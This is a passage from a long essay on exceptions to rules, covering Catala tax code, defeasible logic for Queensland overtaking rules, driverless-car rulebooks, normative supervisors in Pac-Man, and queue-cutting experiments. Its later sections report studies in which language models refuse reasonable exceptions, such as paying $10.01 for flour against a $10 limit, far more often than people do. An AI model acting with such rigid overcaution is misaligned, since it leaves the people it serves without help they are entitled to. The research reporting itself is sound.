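The two readings of "not" give different answers because they place the burden of proof on different sides, which determines who loses when nobody knows the facts. Under the reading that Parliament intended, anyone who denies that the baby is a citizen has to show that neither parent qualifies, whereas the mistaken reading would require someone to find a qualifying parent on the baby's behalf.

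Sartor traces the connection between exceptions and proof to Leibniz, who held that a law applies unless the person relying on an exception proves it. Suppose a statute makes people liable for damage they cause voluntarily, unless they acted in self-defence. The injured person has to prove the damage but doesn't have to prove that there was no self-defence. If the drafter had made "and did not act in self-defence" a condition of liability, the injured person might have had to prove that too. A drafter who wants this wording without the extra burden can add a presumption that there was no self-defence.

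Failing to prove an exception therefore leaves the general rule in force, but does not show that the exception's conditions were unmet. In American tax disputes, taxpayers generally have to prove that they qualify for an exclusion. If the couple with a gain of $430,000 cannot prove that the husband lived in the home for two years, their limit falls to $250,000 and $180,000 becomes taxable, even if he did live there.

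In Catala, a condition similarly counts as false unless a rule makes it true. But the program stops if it needs information that nobody has supplied, so someone has to enter the periods when the husband lived in the home. An empty list means that he never did. Whoever fills in the form therefore decides what the couple has proved.

A Prolog program fails to show something when it runs out of rules and facts to try, while a court has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Negation as failure determines who loses when there is no evidence, but not how much evidence is enough. Sergot and colleagues add that the closed-world assumption is unsafe where another law might contain a further exception, since finding every provision that bears on a case is notoriously hard. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, discusses PROLEG, a legal programming language that uses default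 values to represent burdens of proof.

### What Catala has found and where it is used

Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. They compared their program's answers with those of the official online simulator and found no differences. They then read the simulator's source code and found that it mistakenly applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although article L755-12 exempts them. The simulator's developers corrected the mistake after the researchers reported it.

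The programmers had missed an exception, the kind of error Catala is meant to prevent. But the team found it by reading code, after the test cases had failed to reveal it. Writing the law in Catala had made them go through every article closely, and they might have caught the same mistake by working as closely in another programming language.

Merigoux and colleagues also asked 18 French law students with no programming experience to read the code for paragraph (a), in which the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after such a short introduction. It is also a warning, since the other five were ready to approve faulty code. A tax lawyer might do better, because the students did not know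 American tax law.

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary code. The proof cannot show that the programmer understood the law, so Catala relies on lawyers and programmers working side by side. The 2021 team needed four two-hour sessions of this joint work to code about 15% of section 121, up to paragraph (b)(4).

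By March 2026, Catala's developers had completed two proofs of concept, one with France's national family benefits fund and one with its tax administration. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports both and says that Catala could eventually make administration faster and more reliable. A proof of concept shows that a program could do a job, not that it is already calculating anyone's actual benefits. Release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law* describe the language as close to version 1.0.

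According to a review in Jotwell, Lawsky and her collaborators have been writing parts of the US tax code in Catala. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) argues that large language models and programming languages designed for tax law now make it realistic to formalise much of its substance. Officials could then use the same formal version to explain the law and to test it for consistency. In *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Marks (2026) reviews a newer article by Lawsky and describes a tax code full of overlapping provisions and gaps. A search for couples who trigger two exceptions at once could find some of the overlaps before taxpayers encounter them.

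### Limits that courts add

A program based on the text of a statute leaves out what courts have added to it. In one case under section 121, a couple named Gates began remodelling their home in 1999 but ended up tearing it down and building a new house on the same site. They sold the new house in 2000 without having lived in it, at a gain of $591,406. As The Tax Adviser reports, they claimed a $500,000 exclusion, but the Tax Court ruled in 2010 that they were not entitled to it.

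The text of section 121 contains no exception for rebuilt houses. The court had to decide whether the Gateses had sold the property they had used as their main home. A Catala program would take as input the periods when they lived in "the property". If a clerk entered their years in the old house, and they met the other conditions, the program would calculate a taxable gain of $91,406. If the clerk entered only time in the new house, the whole gain of $591,406 would be taxable. The code is the same in both cases, so the court's decision affects the result only through what the clerk enters.

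A defender of Catala can reply that this dispute is about the meaning of a word, and that Lawsky's argument concerns the reasoning that comes after such disputes. That reply doesn't cover cases in which judges create a new exception. Sartor describes an American employee, Olga Monge, whose contract had no fixed term. Under the existing rule, either side could end such a contract for any reason or none. In 1974 a court held that an employer who does so out of malice or retaliation breaks the contract. The judges added an exception that prevails over the old rule instead of rewriting the rule.

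A Catala program written before the decision would have treated the dismissal as lawful, and it would have reported no conflict because it contained only one rule. Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to areas such as taxes and benefits, where applying the law should take little judgement. The British Nationality Act was convenient for the same reason, since no court had yet interpreted it when Sadri translated it in 1983.

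Another language that Grimmelmann describes, s(LAW), gives one answer for each reading of an ambiguous legal term. For the Gateses, it could have shown both taxable amounts, but only if the programmer had realised that "property" might mean the house or the land under it.

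## Overtaking in Queensland: traffic rules for driverless cars

Section 140 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* bans overtaking unless the driver "has a clear view of any approaching traffic" and can overtake safely. The software in a driverless car has a fraction of a second to work out whether the view is clear, so it can't ask a person. *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) translates this and related sections into defeasible deontic logic, which combines rules that have exceptions with obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

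Writing [F] for a prohibition and [P] for a permission, and shortening the names, section 140 becomes:

- r140: ⇒ [F] overtake
- r140e: clear-view, safe ⇒ [P] overtake
- r140e ≫ r140

The first rule has no premises, so the ban applies unless something defeats it. The second rule is the exception, and the third line ranks it above the ban.

### Strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters

A theory in this logic consists of facts, three kinds of rule and a ranking called the superiority relation. Bhuiyan and colleagues explained the parts in an earlier paper, published in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023). Their examples concern "edge filtering", in which a motorcyclist rides past slow traffic along the edge of the road:

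- A strict rule has no exceptions: motorbike → vehicle.
- A defeasible rule gives way to contrary evidence: motorbike ⇒ may-edge-filter.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one: no-full-licence ⇝ ¬may-edge-filter. If the rider has no full licence, this rule stops us from concluding that the rider may edge filter, but it doesn't prove the opposite.
- The superiority relation settles conflicts. If another rule is vehicle ⇒ ¬may-edge-filter, the programmer can rank the rule about motorbikes above it.

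The ranking resembles Horty's priorities between defaults, but the two logics use it differently. In defeasible logic, a conclusion q is provable if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone, or if it meets three conditions:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that all its premises are provable.
2. The facts and strict rules alone do not prove ¬q.
3. Every rule for ¬q, including any defeater, either fails because the reasoner can show that one of its premises is unprovable, or loses to a stronger rule for q that applies.

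If two opposed rules apply and neither is stronger, the reasoner draws neither conclusion. Reiter's logic would give two extensions here, while defeasible logic always gives a single set of conclusions. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that, for rules without variables, the time needed to compute this set grows only in proportion to the size of the theory.

### Overtaking a long vehicle

In the main example from Bhuiyan and colleagues, a driverless car is about to pass a long vehicle on the right. The long vehicle is signalling a right turn and displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. Section 143 bans passing such a vehicle on the right unless it is safe, and section 140 also applies.

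Bhuiyan and colleagues used five sections of the regulation and 38 basic statements, or "atoms". A smaller version needs only the rules for section 140 and these additions:

- r143: turning-right, signalling, sign ⇒ [F] overtake
- r143e: turning-right, signalling, sign, safe ⇒ [P] overtake
- r143e ≫ r143
- r140 ≫ r143e

Suppose the long vehicle is turning, signalling and displaying the sign, and there is enough space to pass safely, but nothing shows that the car has a clear view. The reasoner proves the prohibition:

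1. r140 applies because it has no premises.
2. r140e opposes it but fails, because nothing establishes a clear view.
3. r143e also opposes it, and applies because passing is safe. It loses to r140.
4. The result is [F] overtake.

Now add the fact that the car has a clear view:

1. r140e applies, and no rule for the prohibition is stronger, so the reasoner can no longer prove [F] overtake.
2. r140e supports the permission. r140 opposes it and loses to r140e.
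3. r143 also opposes the permission and loses to r143e.
4. The result is [P] overtake.

Bhuiyan and colleagues got the same two answers when they ran their full encoding in Turnip, a reasoning program. In the second scene, each exception defeats a different ban, and neither outranks both. The third proof condition allows the exceptions to work together in this way because the rule that defeats an opposing rule need not be the one that first supported the conclusion.

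The general rule still applies when information is missing, just as it does when a tax exclusion has not been proved. If dirt covers a camera and the software cannot establish that the car has a clear view, the car may not overtake.

### Strong and weak permission

The regulation doesn't state the last priority in the example, r140 ≫ r143e, so it is easy to forget. In the regulation, section 143's exception lifts only that section's own ban, but in the code it grants permission to overtake, which also conflicts with section 140. Without the priority, the two rules block each other in the first scene, and the reasoner can prove neither a prohibition nor a permission.

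Whether the car may then overtake depends on what "permitted" means. An act is weakly permitted if no prohibition of it can be proved. It is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it and no conflicting rule blocks that rule. Governatori and three colleagues showed how to compute both kinds of permission in a 2013 article. Without the extra priority, overtaking in the first scene is weakly but not strongly permitted. Software that checked only for prohibitions would therefore let the car pull out without a clear view.

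Requiring strong permission for every act would be too strict, since no section expressly permits drivers to overtake with a roof rack. A sensible compromise is to require it only for acts that some rule bans. Bhuiyan and colleagues instead use the standard definition of [P] x, the absence of an obligation not to do x, which does not distinguish strong permission from weak permission.

Writing the exceptions as defeaters would still require the extra priority, because a defeater blocks every opposing rule that isn't ranked above it. It would also leave only a weak permission in the second scene, because the two exceptions would still stop the reasoner from proving the prohibition, but no rule would grant a permission.

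### "Do A; failing that, B"

Defeasible deontic logic can also express what someone must do after breaking a rule. It uses a reparation chain, written with the sign ⊗:

⇒ [O] ¬fence ⊗ white-fence

This means that a cottage must not have a fence and, failing that, the fence must be white. The second duty comes into force only if the reasoner can prove both the first duty and its violation. Inland, a cottage with a fence meets both conditions, so the fence must be white. By the sea, a stronger rule permits fences, so neither duty is in force and the owner may paint the fence any colour. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* reads the cottage regulations the same way.

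A chain differs from a choice, because someone told to have either no fence or a white one complies fully by having a white one, while under the chain a white fence only makes up for the violation of having a fence. Similarly, drivers who breach section 140 and pay the fine, which is at most 20 penalty units, have still overtaken illegally.

The published encodings of sections 140 and 141 contain no chains, but car designers could use chains to plan for mistakes. One such chain might be "do not overtake without a clear view; if you do, return to your lane as soon as there is room".

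### Turning "safe" into a number

To apply the logic, someone has to decide when each atom is true. Bhuiyan and colleagues recorded a 13.5-second manoeuvre in a driving simulator, which reported the position and speed of each vehicle every 0.05 seconds. For each atom, they hand-wrote database queries and a test to apply to the answers. "Safe" depends on calculations of following distance and lane changes taken from earlier research, so overtaking can count as safe even when the car has no clear view.

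Simple atoms can also be defined incorrectly. One section refers to vehicles making a U-turn from the centre of the road. The printed test places a vehicle there if its lane number is at least ⌊total lanes ÷ lane number⌋ and less than the total number of lanes. On a road with three lanes, the test correctly selects lane 2. On a road with two lanes, lane 1 fails the first condition and lane 2 fails the second, so the test never places a vehicle in the centre, and the reasoner could reach the wrong answer even if it applied every rule correctly.

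Translating the text into a formal encoding can also introduce mistakes. Section 141 bans overtaking on the left, and the workshop paper encodes it as a ban with seven permissions that override it. One exception lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so. The encoding reuses an atom about passing safely "in a marked lane", although this exception doesn't require a marked lane. A car following the encoding could therefore wait behind a broken-down vehicle on an unmarked road when the law would let it pass. The paper's encoding of section 140 also puts a negation inside the prohibition, so read literally it forbids drivers from not overtaking.

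In the same proceedings, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use the term "congruence problem" for this need to match the system's interpretation of a traffic rule to the legal one. United Nations regulations require manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system complies with local traffic rules, and a formal proof of compliance shows little if the formal rules differ from the law.

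### Four hundred human judgements

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their encoding by comparing its results with people's judgements. They created eight overtaking scenarios, each with two manoeuvres that were clearly legal or illegal and three that were borderline. If the calculated safe distance was 10 metres, for example, gaps of 1 or 20 metres were clear cases and gaps of 9 or 11 metres were borderline.

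The participants were eight driving instructors, who served as the experts, and 24 ordinary drivers. They watched videos of the manoeuvres, decided whether each was legal, and gave a reason if they thought it wasn't. Six ordinary drivers and four instructors judged each manoeuvre, making 400 judgements in all. The table shows how often they agreed with the program:

| | Legal or illegal | Reason for illegality |
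|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline cases | 59% | 59% |

These averages combine the instructors with the ordinary drivers, so they don't measure how well the program matched expert opinion. Bhuiyan and colleagues call the results promising. They expected agreement to approach 100% in clear cases and 50% in borderline ones, where people should find it hard to decide.

But agreement near 50% could also mean that people are confident and draw the line elsewhere. Suppose everyone thinks a safe gap is at least 15 metres. They will call gaps of 9 and 11 metres illegal, while the program classifies only the 9-metre gap as illegal, so they will agree with it half the time. Their judgements will also match the program's at 1 and 20 metres. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report the judgements at each distance.

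The 16% disagreement in clear cases is also hard to interpret. Bhuiyan and colleagues did not ask participants why they considered a manoeuvre legal, and they acknowledge that details can be hard to see on video. A participant who disagreed might have misjudged a distance, misremembered the law or found an error in the encoding. Australian courts decide what the regulation means, so even unanimous agreement among the instructors would not settle it.

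The test also combined the exceptions with the numerical thresholds, so it does not show how much the logic itself contributed. The system did not run in real time, and the researchers left its computing speed for later work.

### Ranking rules by how badly a car breaks them

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy instead treat a rule as a function that gives each possible course of events a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. A speed limit might score the time a car spends above it, and a rule against harming people might score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

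A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the ranking is complete, the software compares paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties.

No path is ruled out in advance, so a car always has a least bad option. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing the line, so the car crosses. If crossing would cause a collision with an oncoming car, a rulebook can treat collisions that are the car's fault as worse than other collisions. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

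A drawback of the strict ranking is that even a small improvement on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any amount of time the car spends over the line. Programmers can allow trade-offs between two rules by giving them the same rank and merging them into one weighted score, but someone then has to choose the weights.

Censi and colleagues also prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook preserves every strict preference already in it. Engineers can therefore refine a car's behaviour without undoing earlier decisions. Legislators, by contrast, often add an exception in order to change the result in some existing cases.

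### A stopped van behind a solid line

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane in front of a driverless car, and a single solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane. The car has a clear view of an empty road.

Section 132 of the Queensland regulation requires drivers to stay to the left of the line. Section 139 lets them cross it to avoid an obstruction if they have a clear view, can cross safely, and find it "necessary and reasonable" in the circumstances. When the line is solid, drivers must also take the hazard of crossing into account in deciding what is reasonable. In defeasible deontic logic:

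- r132: solid-line ⇒ [F] cross
- r139: obstruction, clear-view, safe, necessary-and-reasonable ⇒ [P] cross
- r139 ≫ r132

All the premises of r139 hold, so the car may cross and breaks no rule.

For the rulebook, we can adapt an example in which Censi and colleagues give each path a score of 0 or 1:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 |
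| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the rule against being blocked ranks highest, the car crosses here too, but it violates the rule about lanes. It commits this minor violation to avoid a more serious one.

A programmer could make the methods agree by setting the lane score to zero whenever section 139 applies. But Censi and colleagues generally expect that a car may have to violate a rule for a greater cause, and they aim to limit the violation. This is useful when every available path is illegal, because defeasible deontic logic as used in Queensland would prohibit all of them without ranking them. The logic also has a gap in the van scene, where it permits the car to cross but does not require it to, so a car that waited indefinitely would also comply with both rules.

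Small changes to the scene can make the methods prescribe different actions. If the van is waiting at a red light, it is not an obstruction, because the regulation excludes vehicles stopped in traffic, so r139 fails and the ban applies. Under the rulebook, the car would still pass the queue unless the rule about blocked paths made the same distinction. If the van has broken down but there is just enough room to pass it inside the lane, crossing may no longer be "necessary". Crossing would still be the preferred option under a rulebook that ranks distance from obstacles above lane keeping.

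In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) describe a robotic vehicle that would not cross a continuous line and so got stuck behind an unloading truck. They point out that a police officer at the scene might even order a driver to cross the line.

### Pac-Man with a supervisor

Norms can also filter the actions of software that has learned by trial and reward. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues tried this with the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player usually runs from ghosts but can eat them for points after swallowing a power pellet. In their "vegan" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Before each move, a "normative supervisor" translates the norms and the state of the game into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover called SPINdle finds the moves that comply. The learning agent then chooses the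 compliant move with the highest expected reward.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* describes a version of the supervisor that uses answer set programming instead. Its experiment trained the agent on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000. A "vegetarian" version bans eating the blue ghost but no other ghost. Another norm forbids Pac-Man to stand still where a ghost could run into him and be eaten, but he may still end up eating one.

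Any filter that checks one move at a time can allow a series of compliant moves that leaves no compliant move available. For example, a car may legally start to overtake and then meet a truck coming round a bend before there is room to return to its lane.

Neufeld's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), also uses the supervisor during training. The agent is punished for violations, so it can learn to avoid positions that lead to them. The tests use a much smaller game, with one ghost and one power pellet on a five-by-three grid, and eating the ghost earns 200 points. Pac-Man's only duty is to be "benevolent", and further rules define what counts as not being benevolent, such as eating a person.

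In this work, people write the norms in advance. The 2025 proposal partly removes that requirement by having an agent learn one of Horty's default theories from feedback. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents a complete pipeline for building learning agents that take norms into account. None of these games tests whether a supervisor could handle traffic, where the facts come from imperfect sensors.

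### What the authorities expect of robotaxis

Companies now run driverless taxis on public roads, and what a car must do next can depend on whether a manoeuvre counts as an exception to a traffic rule or a violation of it. Germany already allows robotaxis in principle (Kizilirmak 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). Under a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it.

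If Germany had Queensland's rule about obstructions, crossing the line to pass the broken-down van would be legal, and a car using defeasible deontic logic could do so without human approval. A car using the rulebook above would still record a violation. If its software treated every recorded violation as a breach of the law, the car would stop and call the supervisor.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The law makes it easier to report a breach, but doesn't specify when a driverless car may depart from a rule.

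Stopping can also cause harm. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a new penalty for robotaxis that are in the way for more than 30 minutes. A car that stops in front of a fire station because the only way out is across a solid line may obey the lane rule and still get its operator fined. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that robotaxis also need clear rules for "exceptional" situations. For the car outside the fire station, such a rule would have to state whether the line or the fire engine takes priority, and whether the car may cross before a human supervisor answers.

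## Cutting in line: exceptions that no rule lists

Most people can tell at once when a deli customer may go straight to the front of the queue, even though no regulation spells this out the way Queensland's road rules state when a driver may cross a solid line. If you drop your spoon after buying soup, you can ask for another without queuing again. But you probably can't skip the queue to buy a second soda, even if it would delay the queue no longer than someone asking for tap water.

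### Twenty-five reasons for cutting in

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied 25 cases in which someone wanted to go to the front of a line, each for a different reason. Twelve cases were set in a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. They recruited 407 people online and used the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one setting and said whether going to the front was OK.

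Participants also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, including the cutter and the first, middle and last person in line. They also answered a question about what would happen if everyone in the cutter's situation did the same, a test that philosophers call universalization. Half answered these questions before judging the cases and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference.

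The answers do not fit a simple rule, because the share of people who approved of cutting varied by degrees from case to case. Under a strict "don't cut" rule, they would have rejected every case. Under a rule that allowed cutting only by people who did not want the main service, such as buying food, they would have accepted some cases unanimously and rejected the rest. The second rule would also turn away a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar, but *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 88% of respondents would let this customer order without waiting. Fewer than 5% would let an airline passenger with three hours to spare skip ahead.

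Ratings of the effect on other people helped predict participants' judgements, and universalization correlated most strongly with those judgements. The cutter's benefit had no detectable influence, so Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only the burden on others. This is hard to believe of the diabetic customer, whose need is the only reason to make an exception. Ratings of the cutter's benefit also did not clearly vary with the reason for cutting, which suggests that the question did not measure need very well.

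The purpose of a queue explains other exceptions. Jin and colleagues suggest that queues exist to distribute something in an orderly way while treating everyone's claim as equal. A deli customer who has waited and received the wrong order may return straight to the counter, because the deli has not yet met that customer's claim.

### Computing a judgement from features

Awad and colleagues built a model of these judgements called a SEP-net, short for "scenario, evaluation, preference". It works in three steps:

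1. Fix the scenario, such as a customer at a deli who has dropped a spoon.
2. Estimate the evaluations, such as how much the last person in line would lose.
3. Choose the preferred answer for that combination of scenario and evaluations.

In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the best version predicted 78.7% of individual answers. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did equally well but took five times as long to train. A harder test would leave some reasons, such as a dropped spoon, out of the training data and have the model predict people's answers about them.

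Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated the features directly. They made videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to get it sooner. In each of 39 scenes, 49 participants rated this character's action from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). The researchers also simulated what would happen if every character felt free to head straight for the water. They then fitted an equation to the average ratings:

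rating = 4.33 + 4.12U + 41.99W + terms for harm and inequality

W is the total time the group saves because one character leaves the line. U is the total time it would save if everyone felt free to do so. Both are expressed as multiples of the time the last character needs when everyone queues.

To see how the equation works, suppose that a character leaves the line and saves a tenth of that time, and that nothing changes for anyone else. W is then 0.1, and the harm and inequality terms are zero. The rating depends on the layout:

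| Layout | U | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field with plenty of water | 1 | 4.33 + 4.12 + 4.20 | 12.6 |
| Narrow path that would jam | −4 | 4.33 − 16.48 + 4.20 | −8.0 |

Nobody loses any time in either scene. Under the equation, the second character's action counts as unacceptable only because of what would happen if everyone did the same.

The full equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the average ratings, compared with 0.84 without universalization. In separate analyses of each participant, universalization helped to predict the judgements of 64%. No participant condemned every departure from the line. The individual weights need cautious interpretation, because the equation rates leaving the line as more acceptable when it widens the gap between the first and last to finish, which few people would defend as a principle. Overlapping measures can produce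 such results. *How universal is universalization?*, which extends this research to other countries, notes that earlier participants were all English-speaking residents of the United States.

In the notation for semi-normal defaults, the queue rule could be:

in-queue : must-wait [¬may-cut]

To list exceptions, a programmer would add a rule for each one, such as "whoever has dropped a spoon may cut". Here the program instead calculates "may cut" from the delay, the purpose of the queue and what would happen if everyone did the same. A few features can therefore cover cases nobody has thought of, although a particularist like Dancy would doubt that any fixed set of features is enough. The disadvantage is that two people who know the same rule can reach different answers, because they estimate the delay differently or weigh it differently.

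### No vehicles in the park, no dogs in the restaurant

A rule's official wording can conflict with its purpose. In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars even if roller skates are debatable. Fuller asked about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it endangers nobody. Fuller concluded that we cannot apply even a clear rule without considering its purpose.

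In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a hypothetical gatekeeper lets an ambulance into the park. If the park's owner later asked whether any vehicles had entered, the gatekeeper would have to say yes to be honest, but could explain that an ambulance seemed okay. On this view, the exception comes from the rule and not from the meaning of "vehicle", just as the exception for overtaking does not change the meaning of "lane".

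Researchers have tested the dispute with a simpler rule. They told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who, after a dog ran around and barked, banned dogs to stop customers from being a nuisance to others. Each volunteer judged four of eight possible breaches. Of those asked about a badly behaved dog, 97% said that its owner broke the rule, while 7% of those asked about a goldfish said the same of the person who brought it. A guide dog falls under the rule's wording but not its purpose, and 48% of those asked about one saw a breach.

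Volunteers also rated from 1 to 7 how clearly each animal or object was a dog and how much it bothered other customers. In an analysis that included both ratings, each extra point on the dog rating doubled the odds that a volunteer saw a breach, while each extra point on the bother rating raised them by about half. In follow-up experiments that varied wording and purpose separately, wording again had the larger effect. People therefore rely heavily on the text, as Hart argued, but also consider the purpose, as Fuller argued.

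The volunteers said whether someone broke the rule, while participants in the queue study said whether cutting in was OK. The 48% who thought the guide dog broke the rule would not necessarily turn the dog away, since they could see its presence as a justified violation instead of an exception.

### Flour for $10.01

In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested whether language models could predict human judgements about exceptions. They used 148 vignettes, 66 about queues, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about jumping into a pool at a summer camp. Most models did little better than chance, and many made nearly all their mistakes in one direction. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was too strict in 98.5% of its errors, while another model, ALBERT, was too lenient in all of its errors. Prompting InstructGPT to consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose raised its score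 from 54 to 64 out of 100, compared with 49 for random guessing.

Those models are long obsolete. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 13 later models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked them to make decisions rather than predict what people would say. In one scenario, the model is shopping for a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10. The model is asked whether it would buy the cheapest flour available, at prices ranging from $25 down to $10.01.

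The study used ten scenarios, each with six versions that broke the stated policy to different degrees. The 303 human participants, all in the United States, saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario. The researchers compared how often people and models refused to make an exception.

At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought the flour. The models usually refused, and GPT-4o argued that keeping to the budget respected the friend's wishes and maintained trust. Most people also made exceptions in these cases:

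- 72.7% accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required its original condition.
- 83.3% drove through a red light on an otherwise empty road to help someone who had fainted.
- 79.1% gave food stamps at once to a family whose monthly income was one dollar over the limit for same-day help.

People became stricter as the departure from the policy grew. Most (59.6%) agreed to deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused when the customer lived 15 miles outside it. The models refused at nearly every level of departure. OpenAI's models as a group refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

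### Three attempts at a remedy

DiSorbo and colleagues first told models to reason as consequentialists, deontologists or virtue ethicists. This made little difference. GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour for $10.01 and changed only its justification. As a consequentialist it warned that the friend might be upset, as a deontologist it cited a duty to follow instructions, and as a virtue ethicist it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity.

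Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step slightly narrowed the average gap between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on the participants' answers, known as supervised fine-tuning, worked much better. The table gives the average gap in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
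| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

After training on explanations, GPT-4o almost always bought the $10.01 flour, giving reasons such as "It's only a penny more". The last row shows that models trained on one scenario also came closer to human judgements in others. The match with human answers got worse when the researchers shuffled the six levels, so the trained models were distinguishing small departures from large ones rather than just becoming more lenient.

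DiSorbo and colleagues call the explanations critical, but only GPT-4o did better with them than with plain answers. That comparison is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so GPT-4o learned from 303 plain answers in each of four scenarios but only 50 explanations in each of five scenarios.

The yes-or-no format also excludes calling the friend, which a sensible shopper might do. GPT-4o suggested telling the friend about the price, but only after leaving the flour on the shelf.

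### Newer models

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Two studies from November 2026 examine related behaviour in newer models, but in both, the models judge whether someone else followed a rule rather than decide whether to make an exception themselves.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on customer-support conversations in Korean, using written rules with exception clauses. In the 36 cases where the client described the exceptional situation only indirectly, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 nano followed it about 90% of the time and two Gemini models about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English.

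*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on whether the same scenario broke a rule when they were given the rule alone and when they were given it in a full set. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of rules, and almost always became more lenient in the full set. The affected rules included "Be warm", but also a rule from OpenAI's guidelines for its models about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. Some leniency could be legitimate, since one rule in a set may override another. But the models might also check each rule less carefully when they have dozens to apply.

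Models still vary widely in how literally they apply rules, and the same model can be stricter or more lenient depending on how it receives the rule. Neither study shows whether a current model would buy the flour.

### When to keep to the rule

Any general rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A law against driving after drinking applies to some people who would have driven safely and doesn't apply to others who are dangerous when sober. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that following the text can still be better overall. It takes less time and effort than weighing every consideration, and people who try to weigh everything may make more mistakes than people who follow the rule. People who disagree about what is good can also rely on a clear text when they make plans.

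The experiments give some support to the argument from predictability. About 60% of participants would deliver a pizza just outside the area and 40% would not, so whether a customer got the pizza would depend on who answered the phone. Models also disagree with one another. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, agreement between models from different companies was 0.55 with Korean rules and 0.71 with English ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Asking for an explanation before the verdict raised these figures only to 0.64 and 0.78.

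Predictability is a weaker argument against exceptions that nearly everyone would make. Most people would expect a friend to pay the extra cent for flour and would be surprised if the friend came back without any.

Strict rules are also harder to evade with a pretext. If a deli serves diabetic customers first, a hungry customer can pretend to be diabetic, and the cashier has no easy way to check. We learn little about this danger from the experiments because the excuse is clearly true in most of the stories. The shirt really was torn, and a doctor's note confirms that a university applicant was ill on the day of a test. The high approval rates show what people consider right when they know the facts, and a company may reasonably be stricter with customers whose stories it cannot check. We can account for pretexts in universalization by asking what would happen if everyone who claimed to be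 diabetic went first.

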